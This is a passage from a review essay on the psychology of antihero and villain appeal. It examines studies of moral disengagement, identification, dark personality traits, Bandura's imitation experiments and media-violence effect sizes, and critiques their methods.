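Nonfans who identified with Bauer and found him attractive enjoyed the summary more, which fits the identification account. Among fans, sympathy was the strongest predictor of enjoyment, and those who approved less of Bauer's behaviour enjoyed the summary more. Janicke and Raney interpret this last result as a sign that fans morally disengage for the sake of enjoyment.

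That reading is hard to accept, because viewers who have morally disengaged no longer condemn the conduct, and these fans did. They may have disregarded that judgment, or enjoyed Bauer's ruthlessness partly because it was wrong, but they had not excused him. Krakowiak and Tsay counted agreement with excuses as moral disengagement, whereas Janicke and Raney inferred it from enjoyment that rose as approval fell, so the two studies can't have measured the same thing.

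The contrast between fans and nonfans is also weaker than it looks. In raw scores, each additional point of approval went with 0.67 points less enjoyment among fans and 0.75 points less among nonfans. Only the result for fans was statistically significant, but the two decreases were similar in size, so they give no reason to think that only fans set morality aside.

Seven predictors are a lot for 40 people, especially when the predictors overlap. Fans who feel for Bauer probably also tend to approve of him. Once the regression accounts for sympathy, the coefficient for approval describes fans who approve of him more than their sympathy would predict, and there may be few of them. The identification scale was also unreliable, since answers to its three questions correlated poorly. This could have hidden a real effect of identification among fans.

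In Janicke and Raney's later study, *Modeling the antihero narrative enjoyment process* (2018), 234 people each watched one of three full-length antihero films. Across the films, people who were more willing to accept violence in general made more allowance for the antihero's conduct. Those who made more allowance identified with him more and liked him more, and this predicted enjoyment. Janicke and Raney concluded that viewers come to like an antihero through identification rather than moral judgment. But their model begins with moral disengagement, which is a way of changing a moral judgment, so morality is still part of the process.

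Feeling similar to the character may also matter. Tsay and Krakowiak's *Character Similarity and Moral Disengagement* reports that readers who identified more with a protagonist saw him as more like themselves, and that readers who saw him as more like themselves excused him more. It uses the Everest story and again has 312 participants, probably the same readers as in the study of excuses, so it shouldn't count as separate support.

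An experiment published in 2024 examined a less obvious kind of similarity, between readers' psychological needs and a character's. Its 185 participants read a short story in which a woman harms someone. Some versions included information about her psychological needs and others did not. The researchers asked participants how important each of three needs was to them and how important it seemed to be to the woman: autonomy (choosing one's own actions), competence (being good at what one does) and relatedness (having close ties to others).

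Readers whose need for relatedness matched hers judged her somewhat better as a person, with a standardized coefficient of 0.17. Those whose need for competence matched hers identified with her more (0.24). None of the three kinds of similarity significantly improved their judgment of what she had done, and neither did identification. Believing that she cared about other people had a larger effect on their judgment of her as a person (0.31) and also improved their judgment of her conduct (0.20). These readers could identify with her without excusing her, which supports the view that identification and approval are separate and counts against the idea that identification leads people to make excuses.

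Getting absorbed in a story doesn't seem to be enough to make readers excuse a character either. Clingman had 92 Dutch secondary school students read Roald Dahl's "Lamb to the Slaughter", in which a pregnant woman kills her husband with a frozen leg of lamb and then serves it to the police. Students who were more absorbed did not excuse her significantly more. Clingman told some students to immerse themselves in the story, but this made no difference to how absorbed they were, so the study couldn't test whether becoming more absorbed would make readers excuse her more.

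### Does liking or excusing come first?

The published models put the same few steps in different orders.

| Source | Proposed order |
|---|---|
| *Expanding disposition theory* | Recognising the protagonist, liking, excusing, enjoyment |
| Krakowiak and Tsay | Excusing, liking, enjoyment |
| *Character Similarity and Moral Disengagement* | Identification, feeling similar, excusing, enjoyment |
| *Modeling the antihero narrative enjoyment process* | Excusing, identification and liking, enjoyment |

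We can't tell from most of the studies which order is right, because they measured excusing, liking and identification together after the story. If people who excuse Craig also like him, the excuses may have led to the liking or the liking to the excuses, and the correlation would be the same. The abstract of Krakowiak and Tsay's paper places excusing between liking and enjoyment, but their analysis reverses the order of liking and excusing.

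The comparison of fans and nonfans is also limited because people choose which series to follow, so fans of *24* may have differed from nonfans before they saw an episode. Janicke and Raney found no significant differences between the groups in empathy or in attitudes toward punishment and vigilantism, which reduces this concern, but the groups could still have differed in other ways. The 2024 experiment assigned its stories at random, but its main results depend on how similar readers felt to the character, which the researchers could not assign.

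Random assignment gives firmer evidence about the effects of whatever the researchers assigned. The motive experiment can therefore show that an altruistic motive makes readers view a character more favourably, but not whether they excused the act before or after warming to the character.

*The Impact of Moral Expectancy Violations on Audiences' Parasocial Relationships* surveyed adults about characters in a popular film franchise before and after a new film came out, so it could measure how they felt before the characters did wrong. Parasocial relationships are the one-sided bonds that people form with someone they know only from a screen. These bonds weakened when characters behaved immorally in the film. So even viewers with an established attachment don't excuse everything. But people whose interest in a character was fading for some other reason might also have judged his conduct more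 harshly, and a survey can't fully separate that effect from the effect of the conduct itself.

A direct test would have to change liking and excuses separately. Researchers could give half the readers a non-moral reason to like a character, such as a good sense of humour, and then have everyone read about the same crime. If liking leads to excusing, the readers given the funny character should accept more excuses. Afterwards, the researchers could offer an excuse to a random half of all readers and see whether those readers then liked the character more. Both effects could be real, with each strengthening the other over a long series.

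Bocian and colleagues' experiments with strangers come close to the first half of this test. Liking a dishonest woman led people to judge her more favorably but not to excuse her dishonesty, which looks more like general goodwill than moral disengagement.

### Enjoyment and appreciation

Morality may also matter more for how much people enjoy an antihero story than for how meaningful they find it. In *Morality Predicts Enjoyment But Not Appreciation of Morally Ambiguous Characters*, Eden, Daalmans and Johnson (2017) found that people enjoyed characters more when they considered them more moral, but did not appreciate them more.

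The first half of that finding did not replicate. Yoshimura (2019), in *Character morality, enjoyment, and appreciation*, repeated the study and found no significant relation between a character's morality and either enjoyment or appreciation. People enjoyed characters more when they felt the characters shared their values. Shared values also predicted appreciation, as did self-expansion, the feeling that a character has broadened your sense of who you are or could be. Sharing a character's values is still partly a moral matter. A viewer who puts family before everything may feel close to Walter White for that reason, even if she rates him very low for morality.

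Meier and Neubaum explain the pattern in their survey by two separate processes, in which liking characters leads to enjoyment and comparing oneself morally with them leads to appreciation. But a survey can't show which causes which, and people who already thought highly of a series may have spent more time comparing themselves with its characters.

Viewers' reasons for watching also seem to matter. Boston University describes a 2016 study in which Tsay-Vogel and Krakowiak found that people who mainly seek pleasure from entertainment excused characters' bad conduct more, and enjoyed the stories more, than people who mainly seek meaning. If people excuse characters mostly when they watch for pleasure, studies that measure only enjoyment will overstate how much excusing contributes to the appeal of antiheroes.

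People can also enjoy comparing themselves with an antihero. In an experiment published in 2015, Tsay-Vogel and Krakowiak asked some participants to write about things they had done that made them proud, and others about things that made them ashamed. Everyone then read about a morally ambiguous character, and those who had written about their shame enjoyed the story more. Tsay-Vogel's explanation is that an antihero makes people feel better about their own failings, because they can tell themselves that at least they aren't as bad as Dexter. That comfort depends on condemning Dexter, so a viewer who had persuaded herself that he did nothing wrong wouldn't feel it.

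## Can people like or identify with a character they condemn?

Fans of Darth Vader seem to enjoy him without defending him, and seldom argue that he was right to choke his own officers. Some viewers go further and share a villain's fears or hopes while still thinking him wicked. By contrast, many explanations of the antihero's appeal depend on something that makes the audience judge him less harshly, such as a good motive or a worse rival.

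### Villains who resemble us

In ordinary life, people tend to avoid someone who resembles them but is obnoxious or dishonest, because the resemblance reflects badly on them. Krause and Rucker (2020), in *Can Bad Be Good?*, proposed that stories remove most of this threat, so a villain who resembles people interests them because he still seems relevant to their own lives.

They began with data from CharacTour, a website with over 232,000 registered users, where people take a personality quiz and become fans of characters. Its staff score each character from 1 to 5 on traits such as solitariness. Rebecca Krause, by then Krause-Galoni, reports in her dissertation, *Consumer Self-Concept and Fantasy* (2021), that each extra point on a trait raised the share of a character's fans who had that trait by 2.39 percentage points for ordinary characters and by about 3.03 for villains. The share of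 solitary fans should therefore be about 12 percentage points higher for a villain who scores 5 for solitariness than for one who scores 1.

Fans also resembled villains in their faults. On average, 16.2% of a villain's fans rated themselves as dishonest, compared with 9.0% of other characters' fans, and 23.3% rated themselves as manipulative, compared with 15.2%. Most fans of villains claimed neither fault. CharacTour shows users which characters they resemble, so some people may have become fans of a villain because the site told them they were similar.

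Experiments can get around that problem. In one, 418 American adults imagined a friend telling them about a new television show with a character called Sam, who was either its hero or its villain. From a list of Sam's traits, they picked the four most like themselves or the four least like themselves. Each person saw only good traits or only bad ones, such as greed and impatience, because people in an earlier version had mostly picked flattering traits as their own, which made the Sam who resembled them nicer too. Participants then rated how interested they were in watching the show.

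The table gives average interest on a seven-point scale for the villains in this experiment and three others.

| What participants considered | Villain unlike them | Villain like them |
|---|---|---|
| A show with Sam, good traits only | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| A show with Sam, bad traits only | 3.85 | 4.74 |
| A second show, with Sam as the "main villain" | 3.88 | 4.38 |
| A show with Alex, a murderer and cannibal | 2.69 | 2.60 |
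| A film to watch alone | 3.99 | 4.42 (not significant) |
| A film to watch on a first date | 3.40 | 2.77 |

People were more interested in Sam's show when he resembled them, even if what they shared was greed. In the film experiment, participants read a text message from a friend, which either said that the villain was like them or didn't mention it. Those choosing a film for a first date had also read that people judge others by such resemblances, and they were less interested if the villain was like them. This supports the idea that resemblance attracts people only when it feels safe. The evidence that it attracts them when they watch alone is weaker, because the increase in interest was not significant. A similar experiment with 394 people found almost no increase (4.32 versus 4.24), although all of them had read the warning about being judged.

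One study tested whether fiction feels safe by asking 100 students how uncomfortable various online quizzes might make a person. They gave 4.92 out of 7 to a quiz that tells you which real villain you resemble, and 3.81 to the same quiz about fictional villains. The ratings for heroes were almost the same whether the heroes were real (2.65) or fictional (2.66). The extra discomfort of resembling a villain rather than a hero was therefore about half as large when the characters were fictional.

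The 418 people in one experiment barely condemned the villainous Sam. They rated him 3.50 on a scale from "definitely a bad person" to "definitely a good person", just below the middle, probably because nobody had told them anything he had done. In the second experiment with Sam, 376 people rated him above 6 out of 7 for villainy, and those who thought him more villainous were very slightly more interested in the show. They recognized his villainy, and it did not put them off. With Alex, whose crimes the researchers described in gruesome detail, resemblance made no difference to interest, though interest was already so low that it had little room to fall.

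All of this is about whether people want to watch a show about a villain. A person can look forward to a show about a villain who resembles her and still hope that he loses.

### Who is most drawn to villains?

Resemblance matters in another way if some people share the villain's moral outlook. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues tested this in a survey of North Americans, using the 1,585 responses that passed their checks for carelessness. They scored three kinds of positive response to villains from 1 to 5. Fascination averaged 3.42. Empathy, defined as understanding villains and feeling what they feel, averaged 2.63. Identification, measured mainly by questions about wanting the villain to succeed and feeling similar to him, averaged 1.92.

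Most researchers define identification to include much of what the survey calls empathy. Given this overlap, the averages show that people see things from a villain's point of view more readily than they support his aims.

The survey also measured psychopathy, a personality trait that combines callousness with poor self-control and that everyone has to some degree. Its correlation with wanting villains to succeed and feeling like them was 0.59, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Its correlation was 0.43 with empathy for villains and 0.34 with fascination with them. So people who scored higher on psychopathy differed from others most in siding with villains and least in finding them interesting. However, everyone answered the personality questions first, and admitting to being vengeful may have made people more willing to admit that they like villains.

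Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues tested whether people who like villains admire their power and not their cruelty. They concluded that ambition attracts people to villains only when it comes with a lack of concern for others. They asked respondents how much they valued power and achievement, which psychologists call agency, and kindness and forgiveness, which they call communion. Subtracting the communion score from the agency score gives "unmitigated agency", the pursuit of power without concern for others. Liking villains had a correlation of 0.32 with agency and 0.42 with unmitigated agency. When the researchers held unmitigated agency constant, the correlation with agency fell to 0.04.

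That conclusion doesn't follow. If two people have the same difference between the scores and one of them values power more, she must also value kindness more, and the two tendencies cancel out. It is fairer to compare people who value kindness equally. Among them, ambition does go with liking villains, with an association of about 0.34 that we calculated from the published correlations. Some of that may reflect other dark traits, since ambitious respondents also tended to be more manipulative.

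Black, Helmy and colleagues (2019), in *Who can resist a villain?*, ran three studies of "dark" characters, including villains and immoral protagonists. People who were more manipulative and less concerned with moral purity liked these characters more. They also showed less imaginative resistance, a reluctance to engage imaginatively with immoral fiction.

*Individuals with dark traits have a heightened connection* (Dolan, 2024) describes a survey by Eliott Doyle, Cameron Kay and Holly Arrow of 473 students, most of them women, with an average age of about 20. The students rated how admirable 25 well-known characters were and how similar they felt to each, skipping any they didn't know. They also rated short descriptions of a typical hero, antihero and villain. Students with more antagonistic traits admired villains and antiheroes more and felt more similar to them, in both the famous characters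 and the descriptions. The links were strongest for psychopathy and everyday sadism, the enjoyment of cruelty, and generally weaker for villains than for antiheroes. The descriptions had no plot, actor or music, so students rating them were presumably responding to the values themselves.

The students as a whole still admired heroes most. Doyle also warned that "someone who likes fictional villains isn't necessarily high in antagonistic traits".

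These surveys measured personality and liking, not whether viewers condemned the character, so they don't prove that people can like what they condemn. A manipulative viewer who admires a manipulative villain may not condemn him. Ordinary viewers who are fascinated by villains but don't want them to win are better evidence that disapproval and attraction can coexist.

Some people may even find villains appealing because the villains are so unlike them. In the second half of her dissertation, Krause-Galoni argues that people under strain choose to play villains as a rest from their own goals. She reports support for this in four studies with 1,003 participants, including people shopping for Halloween costumes and visitors to a role-playing convention. In the first study, 98 people ranked nine reasons why a hero or villain who resembled them might make a story more appealing. They ranked being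 inspired to be a little more like the character much lower for villains than for heroes. Participants who said they experienced a lot of anxiety ranked the fun of watching someone do things they would never want to do higher than other participants did. With nine reasons to compare, one or two such differences could be due to chance, so the first study alone is only weak evidence.

### Following a character and siding with him

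In 1757 the philosopher David Hume wrote that we can't "bear an affection to characters, which we discover to be blameable". If he was right, people who seem to love a villain either don't realize the villain is to blame or love something other than the character.

The film theorist Murray Smith, who co-wrote the villain survey, distinguishes alignment from allegiance, which people often conflate when they talk about identification. A film aligns viewers with a character by following him from place to place and letting them know what he knows and feels. Viewers form an allegiance with him when they side with him because they approve of his actions and attitudes. A thriller can align viewers with a kidnapper by putting them inside his van and letting them hear his heartbeat as the police walk past, without giving them any reason to hope he escapes.

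Smith called siding with an immoral character "perverse allegiance", and argued that many cases only look perverse. As Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and colleagues explain, his main example was Hannibal Lecter, who is witty, cultured and helpful to the heroine. Viewers can respond to these traits and still condemn his cannibalism. A film can also discourage moral feeling altogether. In *Pulp Fiction*, the hired killer Jules delivers a theatrical speech before he shoots, and the film treats the murders so lightly that viewers tend to laugh.

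A. W. Eaton thinks Smith's kind of explanation is incomplete. In "Robust Immoralism" (2012) she borrows Hume's phrase "rough hero" for a protagonist whose vices are serious and central to who he is, who doesn't regret them, and whose virtues don't make up for them. Tony Soprano, the mafia boss in *The Sopranos*, fits the description, as an antihero near the villainous end of the range. Eaton argues that a good work can make us like such a character while we still condemn him, and leave that conflict unresolved. Audiences resist sympathising with vice, so winning their sympathy takes skill. She concludes that inviting sympathy for a bad man is a moral flaw that can make the work better as art.

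In a 2013 reply, Noël Carroll doubts that stories about rough heroes have to be immoral, because a viewer who catches herself rooting for a gangster may learn how easily charm misleads her. His earlier essay "Sympathy for the Devil" (2004) gives a different explanation of Tony's appeal. It argues that we side with Tony because most of the people around him are worse, which makes him the best ally available, as a thief might be in a prison full of murderers. On this account, allegiance is still a moral judgment, but a comparative one, similar to one of the excuses in moral disengagement.

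Eaton and Carroll disagree partly about the value of art, which no experiment can settle. But each of these views also has implications for how audiences respond. If Smith is right, researchers should be able to lower allegiance without lowering alignment. Eaton's argument holds only if the same person both likes and condemns a character at the same time. If Carroll is right, a bad character should lose support when the story offers a better one.

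*A good, a bad, and an evil character* (Salgaro, Wagner and Menninghaus, 2021) came close to testing Smith's claim, though its aim was to study enjoyment. The researchers gave 141 German speakers the opening of José Saramago's novel *Blindness*, in which a man goes blind while waiting at a traffic light. Everyone read nearly the same 2,400 words, and the text follows the frightened man home. The researchers added only about 60 words on his past. In one version he was a doctor who had saved patients in Africa, in another he had taken part in torture at an Egyptian secret service prison, and in the third he was a doctor who had killed prisoners in a concentration camp.

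| The man's past | Sympathy | Empathy | Perspective taking | How entertaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved patients | 4.72 | 5.00 | 5.23 | 3.66 |
| Took part in torture | 4.61 | 5.05 | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Killed prisoners | 3.99 | 4.85 | 4.77 | 3.65 |

All the scores are out of 7. Sympathy fell significantly only for the man who had killed prisoners, while empathy and perspective taking didn't differ significantly between versions. Salgaro and colleagues had expected this kind of split because sympathy, unlike empathy, involves judging whether someone deserves his misfortune. The result fits Smith's distinction well, since readers could follow the murderer through his blindness and feel his fear while withholding some of their sympathy.

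Readers scored 0.46 points lower on perspective taking for the murderer than for the good doctor, but with fewer than 50 readers per version, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about one point. Their empathy scores were only 0.15 points lower, though the groups were too small to rule out a difference of about 0.7.

More surprisingly, readers gave the torturer about as much sympathy as the man who had saved lives, and they found the torturer's story much more entertaining. Eaton could cite this as an example of people liking a character despite his serious wrongdoing. But the readers never said how strongly they condemned him, and they met him decades after the torture, at a moment when he was easy to pity. They might have felt differently if the extract had shown him at work in the prison. The extract also doesn't favour Carroll's explanation, since there is no worse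 companion beside him to make him look good.

### A candidate who broke the law

In both *Blindness* and *The Sopranos*, the audience follows the wrongdoer because he is the main character. An experiment published in *Mass Communication and Society* in 2021 instead made the protagonist's opponent the criminal. It tested whether readers would identify with a morally ambiguous antagonist, and whether doing so would change their attitudes to real criminals.

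The researchers wrote a story of about 1,850 words about two candidates for a seat in the US Congress. Jordan, the protagonist, is young and new to politics, and the story follows his thoughts as he prepares for a debate. His opponent, Peter, is older and seems a little shady. Peter is grieving for his daughter, who died in a drunk-driving accident, and wants to pass a law on drunk driving. Jordan's team discovers that Peter has paid for his campaign through insider trading (buying or selling shares using secret information). After the debate, Jordan confronts him. Peter gives up the race and asks Jordan to take the drunk-driving law to Congress in his place.

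Students at an American university answered questions about criminals and punishment. At least a week later, they came to a laboratory and spent ten minutes writing about three good things or three bad things they had done. The researchers expected those who had just recalled their own failings to feel closer to Peter. Half the students then read a version of the story in which his crime comes out near the beginning, and half read one in which it comes out near the end. The researchers expected students who learned of the crime late to identify with Peter more, because they would already have formed an opinion of him.

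Neither prediction held. Students who wrote about bad deeds didn't identify with Peter significantly more than those who wrote about good ones. Many had confessed to things like eating a roommate's food or missing a class, which are much less serious than insider trading. The timing of the revelation also had no significant overall effect.

After their original predictions failed, the researchers looked at men and women separately, which they had not planned to do. Men identified with Peter more when they learned of his crime late, but women did not. The researchers suggested this might be because Peter is loyal to his daughter but breaks the rules, and earlier surveys had found that men put slightly more weight on loyalty and women on fairness. But there were only 42 men, about 21 for each version, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = .04), so it needs to be tested in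 another experiment.

On a seven-point scale of identification, the students averaged 3.98 for Peter and 5.01 for Jordan. Peter's average is almost exactly the midpoint, and individual scores varied by about a point either way, so many students must have identified with him to some degree, even though they all named him as Jordan's opponent.

The gap of about one point can't be attributed to the crime alone. Jordan is honest, but he is also the main character and the only one whose thoughts the reader shares. No version of the story had an honest Peter, who might well have scored lower than Jordan too. For the same reason, readers' preference for the better man gives Carroll only weak support.

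The researchers next compared identification with Peter with the students' attitudes to real crime.

| Attitude | How the researchers measured it | Relation to identifying with Peter |
|---|---|---|
| Identification with real criminals | Three questions, before and after the story | Increased more (β = .24) |
| Prison sentences for economic crime | Support on a scale to 100, before and after | Became more punitive (β = .27) |
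| Sentences for three specific offenders | Years in prison, after the story only | No significant relation (β = −.07) |

Here β is a standardized coefficient. A student who identified with Peter about 1.1 points more than average would tend to move about 0.28 points further toward identifying with criminals and to raise her support for longer sentences by about 4 extra points out of 100. The three offenders in the last row had committed bank robbery, fraud and tax evasion, and the students sentenced them to 11 years on average. The students did this only once, so that measure couldn't have shown whether anyone had changed.

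The punitive result surprised the researchers, who had predicted that students who identified with Peter would become more lenient. They suggested that these students felt guilt or shame on his behalf and concluded that he deserved punishment. If that is right, their response is close to the divided state that Eaton describes, in which a reader sees a man's troubles from his point of view but still believes he should be punished. It would also be hard to explain by moral disengagement, because someone who has excused insider trading has no reason to want longer sentences for it.

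The researchers wrote that identification caused these changes, mainly because they had measured attitudes before and after the story. Those measurements do rule out the possibility that the students who identified with Peter had held those attitudes all along. But nobody assigned students to identify with him. A more attentive reader might both feel more for Peter and take in more about why his crime was serious. She would then score higher on identification and become more punitive, even if identifying with him hadn't changed her attitudes.

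Another weakness of the result for real criminals is that the researchers adapted its three questions from the scale they used for Peter. Students who had just agreed that they understood Peter's reasons then read a very similar sentence about the reasons of criminals in general, and some of them probably gave a similar answer out of habit. Even if the relation is real, the average student's identification with criminals barely rose after reading about Peter, from 2.70 to 2.76.

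The researchers excluded 33 of the 173 students for not naming Peter as the antagonist. This made sense for a study of antagonists, but a student's feelings about Peter could have affected whether she saw him as one, and the students who liked him most may have been among those excluded.

### How much does condemnation lower identification?

Nurit Tal-Or and Jonathan Cohen tested this in "Understanding Audience Involvement" (2010) by changing what viewers knew about a film's protagonist while keeping his role the same. They gave viewers either positive or negative information about him. Viewers identified with him less after the negative information, but the type of information didn't affect how absorbed they were in the film.

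This is better evidence than the comparison of Peter with Jordan, because here the good and bad characters were the same man in the same film. It may still be compatible with the *Blindness* experiment, in which readers' empathy for a murderer was about as high as for a good doctor. A score for identification usually combines several responses, and learning bad things about a protagonist could lower the total mainly by making viewers less eager for him to succeed, while barely changing how well they understand him. Salgaro and colleagues measured sympathy and empathy separately, so they could detect a fall in sympathy even though empathy held steady. The villain survey similarly found higher scores for understanding villains and sharing their feelings than for wanting them to win.

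The size of the drop depends on the offence and on which response is measured. In *Blindness*, a past as a torturer barely reduced sympathy for the man, while a past as a killer in a concentration camp reduced it by about 0.7 points out of 7, with a smaller and less certain loss of empathy. Peter's one-point deficit probably overstates the effect of his crime, since it also includes the advantage of being the protagonist. For short texts, then, the evidence suggests that condemnation usually lowers identification by well under a point, mainly because people side with the character less. They can usually still see the situation as he does.

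A long series could change this in either direction. The students spent about seven minutes with Peter and had no access to his thoughts, while viewers of *Breaking Bad* spend about fifty hours with Walter White and learn most of his secrets before his wife does. On Smith's account, that should keep them closely aligned with him even when he does things far worse than insider trading. But they also see him commit many more crimes, and the adults who followed a film franchise felt less attached to its characters after seeing them behave badly.

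## When do people copy a character they judge immoral?

Condemning a character usually makes people identify with him only slightly less. It might do more to stop them from copying him, since most people have long practice in not doing what they think is wrong. But the best-known experiment on this, with children of about four, suggests that disapproval does little to prevent copying when the wrongdoer gets what he wants.

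### Rocky takes the toys

In "Vicarious reinforcement and imitative learning", Albert Bandura, Dorothea Ross and Sheila Ross (1963) tested whether children copy an aggressor more when they see his aggression pay off. "Vicarious reinforcement" means seeing someone else rewarded or punished. The researchers randomly assigned 40 boys and 40 girls from Stanford University's nursery school to four groups.

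| Group | What the children saw |
|---|---|
| Aggression rewarded | Rocky attacks Johnny and ends up with his toys and food |
| Aggression punished | Rocky makes the same attack, but Johnny punishes him severely |
| Nonaggressive play | The two men play energetically with the same toys |
| No film | Nothing |

The programme lasted five minutes. Each child then spent 20 minutes in a playroom with many of the toys from the film, including inflatable "Bobo" dolls, and quieter things such as a blackboard and a doll's house. A hidden observer, who didn't know which film the child had seen, counted acts that matched Rocky's, such as lassoing the doll, shooting darts at plastic farm animals and repeating his words. The observer scored other kinds of aggression separately.

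In *Breeding Violence on Television*, a 1968 article in The Harvard Crimson, Bandura wrote that children who saw Rocky win readily copied what he did and said. Those who saw him punished copied little, no more than children who had seen no film.

The researchers also asked the children what they thought of the two men and which they would rather be like. Most of the children who had seen Rocky win chose Rocky, yet all of them criticised him, calling him "mean", "wicked" and "rough and bossy". They chose him because of what he had gained, and one child explained that he "snatched Johnny's toys".

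The children also found fault with Johnny, saying he was a "cry baby" who couldn't control Rocky and that Rocky might have played nicely if Johnny had shared. In Bandura's later terms, this is moral disengagement by blaming the victim. The children condemned Rocky and excused him within a few minutes, whereas studies of antiheroes tend to treat these responses as alternatives.

Bandura concluded that a visible reward can outweigh an observer's values. He had good evidence that children can want to be like someone they call wicked, but weaker evidence that they will do what they think is wicked. Many of the children, especially the girls, copied very little, and Bandura's account doesn't link what each child said about Rocky to what that child did in the playroom. The interview also came after the play session, so it can't show what the children thought while playing.

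The children also copied milder acts than the ones they condemned. Rocky attacked Johnny and took his things, while the children hit a doll that springs back up when punched. A four-year-old can believe, without contradiction, that it is wicked to hit Johnny and fine to hit a doll. The doll's novelty may also have encouraged imitation. Brian Kniveton and Geoffrey Stephenson found in 1970 that children who had already played with a Bobo doll imitated a filmed aggressor much less than children who had never seen such a doll.

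Disapproval does seem to have some effect on copying. Bandura's 1973 book *Aggression* describes an experiment by Hicks in which girls judged how bad various aggressive acts were and later saw another child demonstrate them. The worse a girl had judged an act, the less likely she was to copy it. The girls judged the acts before they had a chance to copy them, so copying can't have shaped their judgments. Together, the two experiments suggest that disapproval makes children less likely to copy and that the prospect of a reward makes them more likely to.

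Bandura explains the effect of Rocky's success by saying that it gives children information about what will probably happen to them if they act as he did. A later pair of experiments with preschool children supports this. Children with no experience of a task imitated choices that had earned a model a reward, but children did not imitate those choices when their own experience of the task contradicted what they saw.

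If observers use a character's rewards as information, they should also notice when that information doesn't apply to them. Bandura gives the example of a police officer, whose approved use of force is unlikely to prompt much imitation because the public knows that ordinary citizens would get into trouble for it. Many fictional villains are even less like their audience. An office worker, for example, can learn very little from Darth Vader's success about the consequences of attacking a colleague.

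### Learning an act without performing it

The children who saw Rocky punished copied little, but they might still have remembered everything he did. Bandura tested this in 1965 by showing 66 nursery school children a film of an adult attacking a Bobo doll in unusual ways. According to Texas Wesleyan University's *Extensions Media Violence*, one group saw a second adult call the attacker a "strong champion" and provide sweets and soft drinks. Another group saw the second adult call the attacker a "big bully" and deliver a spanking with a rolled-up magazine. A third group saw neither reward nor punishment.

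As in the earlier experiment, children who had seen the adult spanked copied less than the others when left to play. The experimenter then offered every child a treat for each of the adult's acts the child could reproduce, and the differences between the three groups disappeared. The children who had seen the punishment had learned as much as the others.

The difference between boys and girls also nearly disappeared. In free play, boys copied considerably more than girls, especially when the adult was punished. In *Aggression*, Bandura suggests that girls knew adults disapproved of fighting by girls, and waited until someone told them it was acceptable.

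When an experiment finds no copying, we can't conclude that the audience learned nothing. People may have learned an act but have no reason or opportunity to perform it. Bandura gives the example of a television viewer who learns gunfighting from westerns but never uses it because he doesn't own a gun.

However, offering treats showed what the children could do, not what they were inclined to do. An adult had asked them to hit the doll and promised them treats for it, so hitting it was no longer misbehaviour. Most adults who read crime novels learn several ways to poison someone, but almost none of them ever do it. What they have learned matters only if they come to want to use it, or end up in a situation that gives them a strong reason to.

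Bandura applied his findings to television, where criminals often do well for most of an episode and get caught just before the end. Producers assumed that this ending undid whatever viewers had learned from watching the crimes. Bandura's results suggest that seeing the punishment discourages viewers from imitating the crimes, but that they still remember what they learned. *Breaking Bad* follows the same pattern over five seasons, with Walter White prospering for most of them before he loses his family and dies.

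A child who copies whatever succeeds should learn violence more from heroes than from villains. *Aggression* reports studies of television from the 1960s and early 1970s in which villains who started trouble tended to fare badly by the end. Good characters who attacked first won 66% of the time, and those who fought back won 84%.

### Viewers who want to be the aggressor

In 2003, Craig Anderson and colleagues reviewed decades of research on media violence in *Influence of Media Violence on Youth*. They listed identification with aggressive characters as one factor that can change how strongly violent media affect aggression, but noted "some inconsistencies in research results". They also concluded that nobody is completely immune to the effects of violent media.

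Elly Konijn, Marije Nije Bijvank and Brad Bushman tested the role of identification directly in *I wish I were a warrior* (2007). They randomly assigned 112 Dutch teenage boys from lower educational tracks to play a realistic or fantasy game that was either violent or nonviolent. Each boy then played a reaction game against a supposed partner, and after each win he chose how loud a noise to blast through the partner's headphones. The researchers told the boys that the loudest settings could cause permanent hearing damage.

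Boys who had played a violent game and wished they were like a violent character in it chose the loudest noise. They chose levels they had been told could damage their partner's hearing, although the partner had not provoked them. The researchers accounted for how aggressive each boy generally was, how much he liked thrills and how often he played video games.

Konijn and colleagues concluded that identifying with violent characters makes players more aggressive. They assigned the games at random, so their experiment can support a causal claim about the games, but they didn't assign the wish to be a warrior. A boy in an aggressive mood that afternoon might both wish he were a warrior and choose a loud noise, and a questionnaire about his usual character wouldn't detect that mood. Some boys may also have guessed that a university wouldn't really let them deafen someone.

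The researchers asked the boys whether they wanted to be like the character, which is closer to the question Bandura asked about Rocky than to identification in the usual sense. A viewer can feel Walter White's fear without wanting to be him, and these results don't suggest that such a viewer is at risk.

The longest study followed people for about 15 years. In the late 1970s, Rowell Huesmann and colleagues asked Chicago-area children aged six to ten which programmes they watched, how realistic the programmes seemed and how much they identified with aggressive characters. The researchers later interviewed 329 of the children as young adults, asked other people about them and checked criminal records.

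Children who identified more with aggressive characters of their own sex tended to become more violent adults. Childhood viewing of violent television also had a correlation of about 0.2 with adult aggression, for both women and men. Men in the top fifth for childhood viewing were about twice as likely as other men to have pushed or grabbed their wives during an argument in the past year, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Childhood viewing of TV violence linked to aggression as adults*. Women who had watched a lot of violent television were more than four times as likely as other women to have punched, beaten or choked another adult, according to the University of Michigan's *Childhood viewing of TV violence affects women as well as men*.

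The "four times" figure is based on few people. A fifth of 329 is about 66, including about 33 women, most of whom had not beaten or choked anyone.

The relation held when Huesmann and colleagues controlled for childhood aggressiveness, social class and intelligence. That makes it unlikely that aggressive children simply chose violent programmes and stayed aggressive. But the controls may have missed other causes. For example, a child whose parents fight, or leave her alone with the television every evening, may both watch more violence and grow up more violent. The researchers also interviewed only about 60% of the original group, and the people they couldn't reach may have differed from those they interviewed.

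A bigger problem is that the study offers little evidence about characters whom the audience condemns. The programmes that the researchers classed as very violent included *Starsky and Hutch*, about two police detectives, and *The Six Million Dollar Man*, about a government agent with superhuman strength, and children who identified with these men were admiring heroes.

People may also be less inclined to want to be like a violent character when he is a criminal. One experiment compared players of police, gangster and sports games. Those who played as police wanted to be like their character more than those who played as gangsters did. The role made no significant difference to players' aggressive thoughts after the game.

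### How large is the effect?

Researchers have disputed the size of media-violence effects for decades, mostly in the case of video games. They now agree more on the estimates than on how to interpret them.

In 2010, Anderson and a different group of colleagues combined the results of more than 130 papers and found a correlation of about 0.19 between violent games and aggressive behaviour. Anna Prescott, James Sargent and Jay Hull (2018) limited their analysis to 24 studies that had followed young people over time, with over 17,000 participants in total. They estimated a standardized effect of 0.11 on later physical aggression after controlling for how aggressive the participants already were, and 0.08 after adding all the other available controls. Aaron Drummond, James Sauer and Christopher Ferguson (2020), who are sceptical of harm, combined 28 samples with about 21,000 participants and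 found a correlation of 0.06.

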